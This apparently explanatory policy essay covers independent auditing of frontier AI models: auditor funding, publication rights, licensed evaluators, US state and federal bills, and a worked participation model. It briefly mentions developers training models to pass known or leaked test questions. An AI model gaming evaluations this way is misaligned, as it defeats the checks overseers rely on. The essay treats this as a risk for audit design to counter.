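AI test results are easier to check than pollution readings in one respect. A factory's smoke varies from day to day, but a second tester can rerun a stored model on the same questions with the same settings. If the first report gave a failure rate of 0.5% and the second tester finds 5%, someone has to explain the difference. But a repeat test doesn't show whether the questions covered the right dangers, and AI has no agreed safety limit comparable to the legal limits on pollution. A developer could also train the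 model to pass the known questions, so the second tester should write some new ones.

A common fund removes an auditor's fear of losing a fee, though a developer can still offer free computing credits, other work or a job. The fund's managers also have to set a price. If it is too low, auditors cut corners, as they did in Gujarat, and if it is too high, it may attract people who are good at winning contracts. If the platform owner manages the fund, auditors will depend on the owner instead of the developer.

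The reform might also change less in AI. Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers, whereas the main complaints about frontier AI testing concern narrow questions, redactions and missing results. Gujarat's factories cleaned up where they feared closure, and AI developers will have less reason to respond to honest audits until bad findings carry a comparable penalty.

### Publication, ownership and portable results

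Giving the auditor a right to publish removes the owner's veto over finished reports. A contract could state in advance that the auditor will publish after 30 days unless an independent panel upholds an objection to a particular passage. The developer may respond by showing the auditor less. It can also pay the auditor to stay silent, unless the law adds a duty to publish that neither can waive.

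A nonprofit has no shareholders with a claim on its profits, but it still needs income to pay its staff. If two developers supply most of that income, it has much the same reason as a company to fear losing them. It could also set up a commercial subsidiary that sells services to the developers it tests. A government-owned platform could be funded by taxes, but ministers might protect a national champion or suppress a finding about a model their own departments use. Spreading its funding over several years and several countries would make it harder for any one government to influence the results, though the governments would be slow to agree.

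Portable results make it easier for developers, auditors and readers to use several platforms. If auditors can take their test records to a rival platform in a common format, an owner that mistreats them risks losing them and their past work. Other platforms can also rescore the same results. The owner could undermine portability by releasing scores without the records behind them, or by signing exclusive contracts. One drawback of portability is that developers can train their models on any test questions that become public. Platforms could share the questions privately, but more people could then leak them.

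### Licensed evaluators

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) set out a proposal they first circulated in 2019. Governments would specify the results they want and license private regulators capable of achieving them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies the proposal would cover.

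One of their examples is red-teaming for biological weapons. A government would appoint experts to judge whether a red-teaming company's methods justify high confidence that a model wouldn't help terrorists make certain toxins. Companies that passed would compete for developers' business, and the government could revoke a company's licence if its work later proved inadequate.

Licensed regulators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, because the licence sets the required quality. This is plausible for self-driving cars, where a government can check quality by counting accidents. Quality is much harder to check when the risk is a rare catastrophe, since a careless regulator and an excellent one may both go years without a visible failure. If experts can't tell them apart either, the careless one can charge less and win the business.

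Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that competition would be hard to sustain with only two or three developers. They want governments to make switching easy so that regulators keep improving, but easy switching also helps a developer find a lenient regulator. Gujarat got more honest reports by not letting firms choose their auditors. A government could combine the two approaches by licensing a pool of evaluators and assigning them by lottery. This would reduce price competition to some extent, but that matters less when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. The licence could also require evaluators to publish their findings, so that no developer could negotiate it away.

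### American bills and laws

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the director of a federal AI standards centre would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", and developers of frontier models would have to obtain a form of outside audit (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026)). IAPP's *A view from DC* reports that large developers would need an audit twice a year and that the draft would shield the verifiers from liability.

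That shield could help a small auditor that a developer threatens to sue, but it could also protect a careless auditor. Hadfield and Clark note that rating agencies had similar protection before the 2008 financial crisis, with no formal government oversight. The draft would provide oversight, but if developers could choose and pay their verifiers, licensing would be the main defence against lenient ones.

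In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, compares proposals for what should happen after a bad finding. Under the draft act, attorneys general could ask a court to stop the developer. Anthropic has proposed letting the government block or deter the release of a model that poses unacceptable risk, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role.

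The states have moved faster than Congress. In mid-September, the Center for Democracy and Technology described recent state laws on outside assessment but only proposals at the federal level. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits, before the federal draft appeared. A New York bill, introduced on July 29 and sent to committee, would cover verification by people who aren't affiliated with a large frontier developer (New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026)). In California, two legislators announced in June that they were amending their bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, to work together (MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026)). The state had two new laws on auditors by September.

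### When strict rules drive developers away

On a voluntary platform, a developer that dislikes the publication rules can leave. Suppose ten developers each have a model, the first with one serious flaw, the second with two, and so on up to ten. Each developer gains 11 in sales and reputation by taking part and loses 2 for each published flaw. If the owner publishes every flaw, developers with up to five flaws lose at most 10 and join, but those with six or more would lose at least 12 and stay away. If the owner publishes only half of each developer's flaws, even the developer with ten loses only 10, so all of them join.

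| Rule | Developers taking part | Flaws published |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, publish everything | 5 | 15 |
| Voluntary, publish half | 10 | 27 or 28 |
| Compulsory, publish everything | 10 | 55 |

Readers of a voluntary platform can therefore learn more under weaker rules, and under the strict rule they learn nothing about the five most dangerous models. But an owner could use this argument to excuse almost any omission. The unreported half may also contain the worst flaws, especially if developers can choose what to hide.

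Making participation more valuable would be better. If large customers refused to buy untested models and this raised the benefit from 11 to 21, all ten developers would join even under the strict rule. Governments could start by buying only tested models.

Legal protection could also attract developers without weakening the publication rules. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a proposal, backed by Fathom and included in California's SB 813, to give companies some legal immunity for possible harms if they prove they meet safety standards. However, people harmed by a certified model might find it harder to win compensation, and developers would gain more from a lenient certificate.

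A legal duty to take part solves the problem only if developers would lose more by disobeying than by obeying. In the example, the worst developer gains 11 from taking part and loses 20 from publication, so obeying leaves it 9 worse off. If the government punishes one refusal in three, the penalty has to exceed 27. In Gujarat, about 30% of the factories in the study filed no audit in a given year, although the law allowed the regulator to close them and cut off their water and electricity. Some said the law didn't apply to them. A government could more easily notice if one of a few well-known AI developers skipped an audit, but it might be more reluctant to shut one down.

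The duty also has to cover foreign developers that sell in the country. It has to specify the tests and what evaluators must publish, or developers could comply by taking the easiest test and keeping most of the results private. With those terms in law, the owner would no longer need to offer lenient reporting to get developers onto the platform. But if the owner also sold them private testing, it would still have a reason to please them, because they could buy that testing elsewhere.
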